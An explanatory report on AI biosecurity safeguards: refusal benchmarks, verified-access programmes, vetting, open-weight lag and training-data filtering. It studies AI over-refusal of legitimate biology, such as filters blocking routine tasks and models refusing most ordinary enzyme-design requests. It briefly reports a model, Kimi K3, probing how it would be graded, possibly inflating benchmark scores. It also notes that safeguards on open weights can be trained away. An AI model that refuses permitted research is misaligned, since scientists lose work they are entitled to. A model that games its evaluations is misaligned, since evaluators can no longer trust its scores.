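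J also has a weakness, because it gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed harmful requests and a percentage point of false alarms. If the rates in the table applied to the million requests above, Grok 4.20 would miss about two of the ten harmful ones and Opus 4.5 would miss none, but Opus 4.5 would refuse about 300,000 more harmless requests than Grok. J favours Grok, but a developer worried about a catastrophe might prefer Opus. A model also shouldn't necessarily refuse the dual-use requests in this test. Most are plausible research tasks, and someone who designs a protein that attaches to a toxin may be working on an antidote.

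*RefusalBench* tests models on requests that a biologist might type into a chat window. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on longer tasks with attached data. It includes 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional ones containing a hazard that the agent had to find for itself. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

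This result sounds worse than it is, because the researchers picked routine tasks with alarming vocabulary and hazardous tasks whose dangers were hard to spot. They also note that some developers might reasonably refuse a few of the routine tasks. But the result does show where many false alarms come from. GPT-5.5 refused 4% of the routine tasks after considering them, while OpenAI's separate filter blocked another 40% before the model could start. Across models, refusal rates on the two sets of tasks were strongly correlated (0.91), which suggests that the filters respond mostly to wording. Wintermute and colleagues hope that agents can do better by examining the biology, but the evidence for this is thin so far. When they asked GPT-5.5 and Grok to judge the hazardous tasks instead of doing them, the models correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6%, compared with 13% before.

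SecureBio's test separates three kinds of request that developers might want to treat differently. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts by experts:

- 249 concern a narrow range of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, which a model should refuse to discuss with the general public.
- 149 concern dual-use research, which a model should discuss only with verified scientists.
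- 144 concern ordinary biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects, which a model should always answer.

Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models all 542 questions, ten times each. The rate of correct refusals in the first two groups ranged from 5.6% to 96.4% across models. Most models answered at least 98% of the ordinary biology questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of correct refusals but answered the smallest share of ordinary biology questions, 76.3%. Most of the questions it refused unnecessarily were close to the boundary, as one would expect from a wide safety margin.

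GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless requests in *RefusalBench* but only about 2% or fewer of the ordinary questions in *BioTIER*. Both figures can be right, because the *RefusalBench* requests are protein-design tasks, while the *BioTIER* questions include many short ones about concepts. A developer that quoted only the *BioTIER* figure would give teachers accurate information but mislead protein engineers about how often the model refuses requests like theirs.

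Scores also change while a model keeps the same name. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July, a few weeks after the first round. Correct refusals by Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while those by GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. Gemini's results on ordinary questions changed by no more than about two points, so a developer can tighten a filter considerably without blocking much more harmless biology. SecureBio now includes safeguard results on its public dashboard, which makes such changes easier to notice.

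### What refusal counts leave out

A count of refusals doesn't show which part of a system did the refusing. This matters to a company that builds a biology assistant on somebody else's model and adds its own filter. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, splits the result into two parts:

total selectivity = selectivity of the provider's refusals + selectivity added by the extra filter

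Selectivity here is the same subtraction as Youden's J, in percentage points. Mahato tested six combinations of model and added filter, and two passed the preset test. Both used a Claude Opus model, whose own refusals contributed 55.3 points. One added filter contributed 0.0 points, and the other reduced selectivity by 4.3 points. Someone who looked only at the final refusals would have credited the filters with selectivity that came from the model.

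The split also shows when an extra filter can't help. Mahato set a limit of 20% on how many legitimate questions could trigger an intervention. Claude Opus 4.8 already refused 33.1% of one set of these questions, and a later filter can't undo a refusal. On 104 new matched pairs, the two systems carried forward still refused more of the dangerous questions than of the harmless ones, but neither could meet the limit.

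Mahato uses "uplift" in the title to mean changes in benchmark scores. The study did not measure uplift in people, and Mahato does not claim that it shows a reduction in biological risk. The study also tried to measure how much useful information remained in an answer after a filter edited it, but none of the automated graders was reliable enough. A similar measurement is missing for fallbacks. A refusal test can record that Fable 5 handed a question to Opus 5, but not how much less useful the answer was as a result.

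A model's refusal rate is also a poor guide to what it produces when it does not refuse. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on SPIKE-Bench, a set of 631 requests for toxin-like proteins. They used prediction software to estimate functional risk, meaning how often the output was both a plausible protein and probably toxic. Its correlation with the refusal rate was −0.05, which is practically zero. One model refused 42% of the requests and another refused none, yet about 24% of all requests to each produced a worrying result.

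The overall correlation hides two patterns. All five models that refused more than 90% of the requests had a functional risk of 1.1% or less, so near-total refusal worked. Among the other 27, models that refused more tended to have a higher functional risk, because they were also better at biology. A weak model can comply with every request and produce nonsense. Testers therefore can't use mid-range refusal rates to rank models by danger unless they also measure ability. Prediction software also has limits, and nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so the results show that refusal counts are an incomplete measure of risk, but not how much real harm is possible.

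### What false alarms cost researchers

In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argues that Anthropic made strong claims about biological danger in June without showing publicly that its model was good at biology. The biologist fears that such claims will lead governments to impose harsh rules. The biologist also fears that people would be unable to ask about their own health or coursework if every new model had Fable 5's original filter.

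The complaint about evidence is reasonable, especially because the filter kept independent testers from fully evaluating Fable 5. The fear that the filter would become normal has not come true so far. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July without a biology fallback and narrowed Fable 5's filter two weeks later.

Anthropic replies that the risk of a catastrophe justified the frustration. Opus 4.8 can explain mitochondria well, so a student whose simple question fell back to it lost little. If each false alarm takes five minutes, the original classifier in the example above wastes about 830 hours per million requests, or 88 hours for each harmful request it catches. The revised one wastes 125 hours, or 13 for each catch. Either would be worth the lost time if the harmful requests were truly dangerous and the weaker model could not fulfill them.

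Refusals do more harm in research, where an automated project may chain several stages of protein design and a refusal at any stage can stop the whole project. Weidener and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refused 84% of enzyme-design requests even when the protein was an ordinary human one. A laboratory that encounters such refusals may have to switch to a less capable model.

Better classifiers can allow much of the harmless work that current ones block by mistake. They can help less in virology, toxicology and molecular design, where the purpose of a request may not be clear from its text, as with live vaccines. In those cases a developer has to know who is asking, so Anthropic plans to reopen these fields through verified access.

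## Giving verified researchers wider access

OpenAI and Anthropic both run verified-access programmes for life scientists. The programmes differ in whom they check, what approved users can access, how closely the company monitors them afterwards, and how easily laboratories outside the United States can join.

### Whom to check

OpenAI checks the organisation and lets it choose the users. Checking every user individually would be the most thorough approach, but a drug company may have thousands of scientists, and it knows far more about them than an AI developer does. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out the process for OpenAI's specialised biology models. Someone authorised to represent the organisation applies, verifies the organisation and describes the research. If OpenAI approves, an owner or administrator accepts the terms and switches the model on for particular people.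 Approval doesn't cover a whole university, so a colleague in another department can't get access just by having an email address there.

The risk of misuse depends on how many people each approved organisation gives access to, as well as how carefully the developer checks the organisation. Suppose one researcher in 100,000 would misuse access in a given year. If a developer approves 500 organisations and each gives access to 50 people, there is a 22% chance that at least one person will misuse it that year. If each organisation gives access to only five people, the chance is about 2.5%. The misuse rate is invented, but the comparison shows why a developer might limit the number of users at each organisation even after checking it.

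Leaving the choice to the organisation also relies on administrators setting permissions correctly. In some ChatGPT workspaces a person can hold several roles, and switching the model off in one role has no effect if another role allows it. OpenAI tells administrators to review every role assignment.

### What applicants have to show

OpenAI has a separate programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, for its general-purpose models. The application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, asks for a verifiable identity, proof of affiliation, authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. It also asks about channels for reporting misconduct and controls against insider threats, such as periodic reviews of who has access. A named person has to watch for these threats and oversee how colleagues use the programme.

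Applicants declare these safeguards by ticking boxes. OpenAI can ask for documents before approval and at any time afterwards, and a false answer is a material breach of contract. This deters a company with assets and a reputation to lose, but has little effect on someone who plans to disappear or has a government's backing.

### What approval opens up

| Programme | Who can apply | What approval gives |
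|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Organisations with a suitable research purpose | General-purpose models for approved biology work |
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery (OpenAI) | Eligible organisations worldwide | An older Rosalind model for everyday research |
| GPT-Rosalind Research (OpenAI) | Eligible organisations worldwide, after further review | The newest Rosalind model, for frontier research |
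| Rosalind Biodefense (OpenAI) | Qualified teams worldwide that are building defences | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life scientists; at first, only invited US organisations | Advanced biology on Mythos models |

Approved researchers still face some limits. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes access for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI's models give these institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still refuse anything associated with weapons. SecureBio's *BioTIER* makes a similar distinction.

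OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind to enterprise customers in the United States in April 2026. It opened access to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The company looks for research with a clear public benefit, good governance and a secure setting. The Discovery tier covers work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Organisations need a second approval for the Research tier.

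OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a program for teams working on tools such as outbreak models and early-warning systems. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences. OpenAI also gave access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, and to selected public-health and biodefence agencies of the United States and its allies. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* lists trusted access for defenders as the first of its five priorities. There is a good case for giving stronger models first to the people who detect outbreaks.

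Anthropic moved more slowly in biology. When it launched Mythos 5 in June, it gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and promised a broader programme later. In September it announced a programme for biology in *Made with Fable 5.1*, saying it had developed this "in partnership with the US government". R&D World reports that only selected US organisations could join at that stage, by invitation. The Arabic news site Arab 48 described adjusted safeguards for drug discovery, biological research, clinical development and manufacturing (*"أنثروبيك" تنقل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى "التجارب البيولوجيّة"*, 2026). With Mythos 5.2, life scientists can apply to join the programme.

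Test scores published by Anthropic give a rough idea of how much researchers gain from approval. On a test of scientific work done by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2, the version of the same model for approved users, scored 75.3%. A scientist whose work resembles that test would gain almost nothing by applying.

Protein design is one of the fields in which safeguards matter more than the choice of model. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on designing new proteins that attach to a target, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. These scores are so close that a protein designer would probably gain more from permission to use either model without safeguards than from having the better one.

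### Monitoring, renewal and withdrawal

Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Some customers will dislike this, because a drug company's questions can reveal what it is working on. Anthropic's planned alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, runs automated checks on conversations that stay in the customer's own storage. Thirty days is long enough to catch one alarming conversation, but less suited to detecting a project whose questions look harmless in any one month and would worry a reviewer only when read over a whole year.

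OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users. It doesn't say why, but the extra review of Research applicants may be meant to make up for the lighter monitoring. If so, OpenAI is relying heavily on that review, because a mistake would give the wrong person access to the most capable model with less chance of being noticed.

Press reports say that Anthropic offers a standard grant for teams, renewed every year, and a high-risk grant for single projects, renewed every six months. Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2 mentions neither, so both periods are best treated as unconfirmed. OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access set no renewal date but require customers to report any material change.

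Renewing access on a fixed schedule catches changes that nobody reports. If a project changes direction at a random moment, a yearly review will detect the change six months later on average, and a half-yearly review three months later. Whether either is frequent enough also depends on how fast the models change.

Trusted Access customers must tell OpenAI about suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. Suspension stops further answers, but the company can't take back those somebody has already read, so early detection matters more than a severe penalty.

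### A vaccine group applies

Suppose eight researchers at an American university want to improve a live vaccine against a childhood disease. Fable 5 keeps passing their virology questions to a weaker model, so they apply for OpenAI's Trusted Access.

The group's first obstacle is that its head needs authority to sign a contract on the university's behalf. The contract would make the university pay if a third party won a claim over use that broke the terms. Government bodies that can't legally accept this are exempt. A cautious university lawyer might refuse, which would end the application before anyone at OpenAI had considered the science.

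If the university signs, the group has to describe its research. Vaccine development is on the list of acceptable uses, but the group still has to decide how broadly to describe its work. "Vaccine research" would cover almost anything the members might do, while "finding out why one weakened strain grows poorly" would require them to write to OpenAI whenever the work changed direction. A reviewer who receives the broad version can't tell from the form whether the group wants to avoid sending updates or to hide what it plans to do.

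The group must also name someone to oversee access. In a team of eight, the obvious choice is the head, who also has the most freedom to misuse the model and the most power over anyone who might complain. A hurried reviewer would accept that choice, though a careful one would ask for someone from the university's safety office.

Later the group also applies for GPT-Rosalind. Planning experiments falls under the Discovery tier and "frontier biological work" under the Research tier, but improving a vaccine could fall under either. The group works with a small company that makes vaccine ingredients. OpenAI allows only internal work by authorised staff, so the university can share its results with the company but can't let the company use the model.

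Six months later, an outbreak begins and the group switches to a related virus that is more dangerous. The members think of this as the same project, but OpenAI might call it a material change. In the same week, someone logs in with the account of a student who has left. The student may only have wanted some old notes, but the contract covers suspected misuse as well as proven misuse, so the group has a day to report the login. The rule is meant to get suspicions reported early, but OpenAI could suspend the whole group in the middle of the outbreak, which gives even honest members a reason to wait until they are sure. OpenAI would be more likely to get prompt reports if it promised to keep access open during a short inquiry, unless there were signs of serious danger.

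### The users Anthropic blocked

Anthropic's September 2026 report of biological misuse is the best-known test of whether a company can recognise suspicious research. Some accounts of it make stronger claims than others. The Hungarian site Qubit wrote in *Biológiai kísérletekre alkalmas laboratóriumot nyitott az Anthropic, ahol az AI ötleteit tesztelhetik* (2026) that Anthropic had prevented people from using Claude to develop biological weapons. Business Standard was more cautious in *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, describing cases in which Claude "could have been used toward biological weapons development" and adding that the findings met some scepticism. Andrew Weber, who saw the report before publication, believed the users were state-sponsored weapons developers.

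The cautious wording and Weber's could describe the same conversations, because a company has to infer why a user asked a question from what else it knows about them. Outsiders can't check that inference because they see neither the questions nor the users. Blocking such users was still reasonable, because wrongly closing a few accounts does little harm compared with the harm Weber feared.

Verified access might not have prevented the misuse, because nearly all of it involved weaker models, which a programme that guards only the strongest models does not cover. Even for the strongest models, what a verification check can catch depends on who is applying for access.

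| Who wants access | Would a check of identity and institution stop them? | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| A person posing as a scientist at an invented institute | Usually | A request for documents |
| A thief using an approved researcher's account | No | Unusual activity, or a report from the owner |
| A scientist at an approved laboratory with a hidden aim | No | Colleagues, insider controls and monitoring |
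| A weapons programme behind a real civilian institute | Rarely | Government intelligence |
| An honest group whose project has become riskier | No | Renewal, or the duty to report changes |

Such checks therefore work best against the individuals Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers, who have a basic technical background and no real laboratory. They are much weaker against the well-funded teams with their own experts that CB-2 covers. Such a team can supply real passports, a real address and a plausible programme of vaccine research, and may look more respectable on paper than a struggling university department.

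Identity checks still have some value against such a team. They force it either to name its institution, which a government may recognise, or to lie and leave a trail of false documents. They also link an organisation's accounts, so a reviewer can notice when several people each ask for part of something worrying. But these benefits depend on how the developer uses the information later, so a company that checks identities thoroughly but monitors lightly loses most of them.

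### Small laboratories and poorer countries

There are good reasons to admit institutions rather than individuals. An institution can supervise its staff, investigate complaints and answer inquiries years later. One check can cover dozens of people. Most of the restricted biology work eventually requires a laboratory, so people without one seem to lose less if they are denied access.

That last argument is weaker than it used to be, because a computational biologist can now design proteins on a rented computer and pay a company to test them. OpenAI's access routes are all for organisations, laboratories or teams, so a retired virologist who consults alone would have to join one of these to get access.

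Small laboratories can apply, but the paperwork takes up a far larger share of their working time. If overseeing access takes 100 hours a year, a four-person laboratory spends 1.25% of its working time on it, while a company with 2,000 staff spends 0.0025%. The laboratory spends 500 times as much time per person, although it has fewer people who could misuse the model.

If the vaccine group were in Nairobi instead of the United States, it could not use OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories, which is open only to US universities. It could still apply for GPT-Rosalind through a commercial agreement, or for sponsorship under Rosalind Biodefense, which accepts qualified applicants from anywhere. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of the model through its programming interface, so cost need not keep the group out. But the offer is for defensive applications, and somebody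 would have to decide whether a vaccine against an ordinary childhood disease counts as biodefence.

Anthropic helps with cost through a team plan for principal investigators at academic and non-profit institutions, and any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project (Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*). But in early September Anthropic was inviting only organisations in the United States to join the biology programme, so a group in Nairobi could not have joined even with unlimited funds.

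This is an awkward result for programmes that developers justify partly as a way to fight epidemics. OpenAI mentions the current Ebola outbreak as one reason for giving CEPI access. If OpenAI's ban on outside users also applies to sponsored projects, CEPI could send its findings to a laboratory in an affected country but could not let the scientists there query the model themselves, even though they may know things about the outbreak that nobody at CEPI does.

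Turning researchers away also improves safety less than it seems to. A laboratory that can't get approval may use an open-weight model instead, and the developer that rejected it then loses a customer and the chance to notice a problem.

Developers could make the test fairer without lowering its standards. A national academy or regional public-health body could vouch for small laboratories and provide the independent overseer they lack. Lone researchers could work under an approved institution's supervision. Developers could also publish how many applications they approve by country and by size of institution. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether small and foreign laboratories fail because they are riskier or because the forms suit large American companies.

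### Who should decide

Companies currently make most of these decisions, and they have some advantages. They know what their models can do, can see how people use them, and can suspend an account within minutes.

They also have interests of their own. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has built a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area and intends to run early-stage drug programmes, although a spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. The chief executive of the drug company Novartis sits on Anthropic's board. According to Qubit, Anthropic avoids clinical trials partly because it doesn't want to compete with customers such as Genentech and Novo Nordisk. A start-up that applies for Mythos presumably has to describe its research to a company that may become a rival and that decides whether the start-up gets the best tool. There is no evidence that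 Anthropic has abused this position, but a rejected applicant would have trouble finding out if it had.

Separate decisions by each company also give dangerous applicants several chances to get in. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and each independently admits 10% of dangerous applicants by mistake. A dangerous applicant who tries all three has a 27% chance of getting in somewhere (1 − 0.9³), compared with 10% under one shared check of the same quality. But a shared check would also exclude more honest laboratories. If each check wrongly rejects 30% of them, 97% of those that try all three developers would get in somewhere, compared with 70% under a shared check. A shared check therefore needs a proper appeal process, preferably run by people who did not make the first decision.

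A public body could run such a check. It could hear appeals, use intelligence that companies never see, and apply the same standard to every developer. Governments already decide who may receive some sensitive research, as the Dutch government did when it required an export licence for Ron Fouchier's flu paper.

As a partner in Anthropic's programme, the US government advises on who gets access to models, but it can restrict access too. After its export-control order in June, Anthropic needed the government's approval to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The order also led Anthropic to disable Fable 5, but scientists in other countries had no say in it. US agencies also use GPT-Rosalind.

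A national gatekeeper would probably favour its own country's laboratories, and might admit an ally's secret programme while excluding a harmless university elsewhere. It could also be slow. In 2012, nobody could quickly arrange to share the withheld details of just two flu papers.

The UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. A public laboratory could be useful even without the power to approve users, because it could test what each level of access adds and whether approved users still face the limits that companies describe. Testing models and vetting people are different jobs, though, and a body that does one well might do the other badly.

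Splitting the power between public bodies and companies seems better than giving all of it to either. Public bodies could set the standard for admission, check each institution once on behalf of all developers, and hear appeals. Companies could decide what their models will answer, monitor use, and suspend accounts in an emergency, but they would have to explain each suspension to the public body within days. Several governments would have to recognise one another's checks, or the laboratory in Nairobi would be no better off. Until they do, the most useful step a company can take on its own is to let someone independent review the applications it rejects.

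## Estimating how long a restriction will last and when to revise it

Requiring verified access is worth the paperwork only while the restricted model offers something people can't get elsewhere. A developer that estimates how long this will last can decide when to review the restriction.

### What ends a restriction's usefulness

A restriction will most likely end when an open-weight model matches the closed model on the same task. The open-weight lag is the time from the closed model's release to that point. Open-weight models also tend to answer more freely. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the prompts on dangerous topics. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, reports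 a similar pattern. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did.

A restriction can keep some value for a while after the first open-weight model catches up, because a large model needs hardware that few people own. They can rent it, but that leaves records with the company that provides it. The price is also falling. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared costs on computer-security tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Someone who runs a model at home leaves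 no records with a provider.

Specialised biology models may offer another route to the same result, and some users find ways around a closed model's safeguards.

### Measuring the open-weight lag

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general ability, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also 8 points apart and came out eight and a half months apart. At that pace, an open model 8 points behind would need about eight months, not four, to reach the closed models' current score.

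The discrepancy probably comes from how "catching up" is defined. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) calls Epoch AI's definition generous. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, still below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. But the uncertainty range for Kimi's score is 148 to 159, so under a lenient definition it could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, or even with GPT-5.5 at 158.2.

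Public tests may also overstate the ability of open models. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate how far behind open models are by almost a factor of two. (Part of the gap on private tests may come from hosting companies that run open models badly.) For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

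| Who measured | Ability | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, summer 2026 | Computer security | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |

The lag on computer security narrowed to 4 to 7 months, from the 6 to 10 months that UK AISI had measured through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks, but only a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. UK AISI states that these results can't be applied to other abilities.

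A lag also depends on what companies publish. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. If all the leading open-weight developers did this, the lag would grow without any change in their technical progress. The lag could also drop to zero immediately if a company published the weights of a leading closed model.

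### Is there an estimate for biology?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the lag for dual-use biology based on several tests. SecureBio gives a lag of around four months in its article on *BioTIER*, but doesn't say that it measured this on biology, and the number matches Epoch AI's general estimate. SecureBio could probably calculate a biology lag from its Bio Capabilities Index.

Individual comparisons differ widely. In August 2025, OpenAI assessed how well its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b would resist tampering. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, a gap that would be less than one question on a 60-question test. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, both open-weight, did about as well. If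 the closed model was o3, which OpenAI used for comparison in this work, R1-0528 had caught up within about six weeks. But the best models were all within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance, so the test may have had little room left to separate them.

Newer results on computer-based biology suggest a longer lag. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 performed much like Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on tests of drug research and large biological datasets. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives July 16 as K3's release date and July 27 as the deadline for releasing its weights, so the lag is five to six months. LatchBio also noticed that K3 kept trying to work out how it would be graded, even when there was no grader. If this raised K3's scores, the real lag is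 longer.

The ranking of models can even reverse from one test to another. In RAND's study of AI agents using biology software, an open-weight model, GLM-5.1, did best, according to *Five Things* (2026). One reason is that Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks. GLM-5.1's successor, GLM-5.2, ranked very low on GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of 129 research problems in computational biology, where GPT-5.6 Sol led with 28.7%. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analyzing biological data, found that the strongest open-weight models often produced a workable analysis but were less consistent and more often failed to deliver the requested file.

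These results suggest that open models catch up fastest on written questions. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, although CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind overall. A developer could reasonably plan for almost no lag on written knowledge and perhaps half a year on long computer-based work. Both lags are guesses about performance on tests, and no trial has compared what novices achieve with open and closed models.

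### Specialised models as another route

Many biological tasks don't need a general-purpose model. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Teran notes in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* that Boltz-1, an open-source model with a similar purpose, came out six months later. Some tools have no such lag because the leading version is itself free. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* describes RFdiffusion3, a protein-design tool that the University of Washington released as open-source software in December 2025 and that is about ten times faster than its predecessor. A survey of 375 such tools found safeguards on only 3%.

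Restricting a general-purpose model can still be useful when a specialised tool is freely available. Specialised tools usually need a user who can choose the right one, prepare the data and judge the output, and an AI agent can take over part of that work. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) also warns that agents may become able to approximate some functions of tools that are not public. To estimate how much help a restriction on the agent could remove, a developer should compare novices who have only the free tool with novices who also have an agent to operate it.

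The gap between free and private biology tools could also widen. NTI expects data shortages to widen it, since a company that runs its own experiments can train on results that nobody else has. The gap will be difficult to measure. Chan and colleagues point out that a model can solve some tests on genetic sequences using simple statistics, such as a sequence's length. An open tool that matches a private one on such a test may still be much worse at biology.

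### What 4, 8 or 12 months would buy

Estimates for general ability range from four to about eight months, and *Five Things* cites Ethan Mollick's wider range of 6 to 12 months for leading Chinese models. A simple timeline shows why the difference matters. Suppose that on 1 January a developer releases a closed model that is clearly better than any alternative at helping with one biological task, and restricts that help from the first day. Defenders need six months to build a countermeasure, such as better software for checking DNA orders.

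| Lag | Open model catches up | Countermeasure is ready | Months of outdated restriction, yearly review | Months of outdated restriction, quarterly review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | End of April | 2 months too late | 8 | 2 |
| 8 months | End of August | 2 months early | 4 | 1 |
| 12 months | End of December | 6 months early | 0 | 0 |

A yearly revision cycle suits only the longest lag. If the lag is four months, then for two-thirds of the year the restriction would withhold something people could get elsewhere. Slow approvals make this worse, because a laboratory that waits three months for verified access would benefit from it for only one month.

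A yearly approval can also last too long. If the developer releases a stronger model every four months, a scientist approved in January will have used two stronger models by December that didn't exist when someone reviewed the application. Press reports say Anthropic renews approvals annually. To avoid this problem, it would need to add a check at each major release.

The early months of delay are the most valuable. Suppose unrestricted access to the ability would add a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a countermeasure ready after six months would halve that risk. Each month of delay before the countermeasure is ready avoids a 1 in 12,000 chance of catastrophe, and each month afterwards avoids half as much. A four-month delay would then avoid a 1 in 3,000 chance in total, and a twelve-month delay would avoid about a 1 in 1,300 chance, which is only 2.25 times as much for three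 times the delay.

The timeline also shows why a restriction should name a level of ability as well as a topic. With an eight-month lag and a release every four months, the developer's newest model is always two releases ahead. A rule that restricts "virology" would never seem out of date, because the newest model would always offer some help that was unavailable elsewhere, but the rule would also keep blocking older kinds of help that had long been available elsewhere.

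### Removing hazardous material from training data

Open models would shorten a restriction's life less if they never learned the hazardous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They flagged suspicious training documents with a quick word filter, then removed those that a classifier judged to contain hazardous biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on the remaining documents.

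O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about hazardous biology but showed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The filtering added less than 1% to training compute. It also held up more than ten times better than earlier safeguards when the researchers tried to train the missing knowledge back in. This is a major advantage for open-weight models, because refusal training is often easy to remove.

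The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone supplies or, if it has web search, that it finds online. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology, and experiments on small models can't rule this out.

Later evidence on filtering is mixed. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data, yet the model came within 1.2 points of its closed counterpart on tacit knowledge. Filtering may therefore leave the most useful kind of help intact, though the filter didn't necessarily fail, since troubleshooting draws heavily on ordinary laboratory experience. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) examined Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences from which its developers had left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. It found that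 further training could restore some of the missing predictive ability.

Filtering also has no effect on weights that people have already downloaded, and it works only if the leading open-weight developers adopt it. *ABC-Bench* lists filtering as a possible measure and discusses an arrangement in which widely available models lack the most dual-use abilities, while accredited researchers can use those abilities elsewhere. This would not meet the needs of some honest users. *BioAgent Bench* points out that hospitals and laboratories with private data sometimes need to run a model on their own computers. A virologist in that position would have only the filtered version.

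### Is a temporary restriction worth having?

Supporters of restriction argue that a delay is worth its drawbacks because defenders can use it. UK AISI describes the lag in computer security as time for people with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities spread without safeguards. OpenAI's programme for biodefence teams applies the same idea to biology. The argument is strongest for defences that people can build quickly. Updating screening software might take months, but building a vaccine factory or improving ventilation across a country takes years, and no current estimate of the lag is that long. The argument also depends on defenders using the time. If no defender has access to the restricted model, or nobody has named a defence to build, the delay only postpones the danger.

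Critics reply that restricting closed models mainly burdens honest users when capable open models are available. SecureBio, which generally favours safeguards, concedes that even the most robust safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. The RAND result is an example, since Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks and an open-weight model did them best. OpenAI reasoned similarly about its own open release in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). It gave more weight than before to what the model would add to existing technology, because it could do little to intervene after release.

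That reasoning is sound for a task on which an open model matches the closed one. It is weaker when the match is only approximate, because an agent that often fails to deliver a finished result is not a full substitute, especially for a beginner who can't repair the work. A government could also respond to the criticism by either relaxing restrictions on closed models or restricting open ones. The criticism is also weak for the topics in *BioTIER*'s most dangerous group, because refusing them hinders almost no honest users, even if an open model will answer them.

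Others would put most of the effort into controlling the physical steps an attacker has to take, whichever model gave the advice. The leading example is screening DNA orders. Companies that make DNA compare each order with sequences of concern, check who is buying, and can refuse the order. This protection remains after someone publishes a model's weights.

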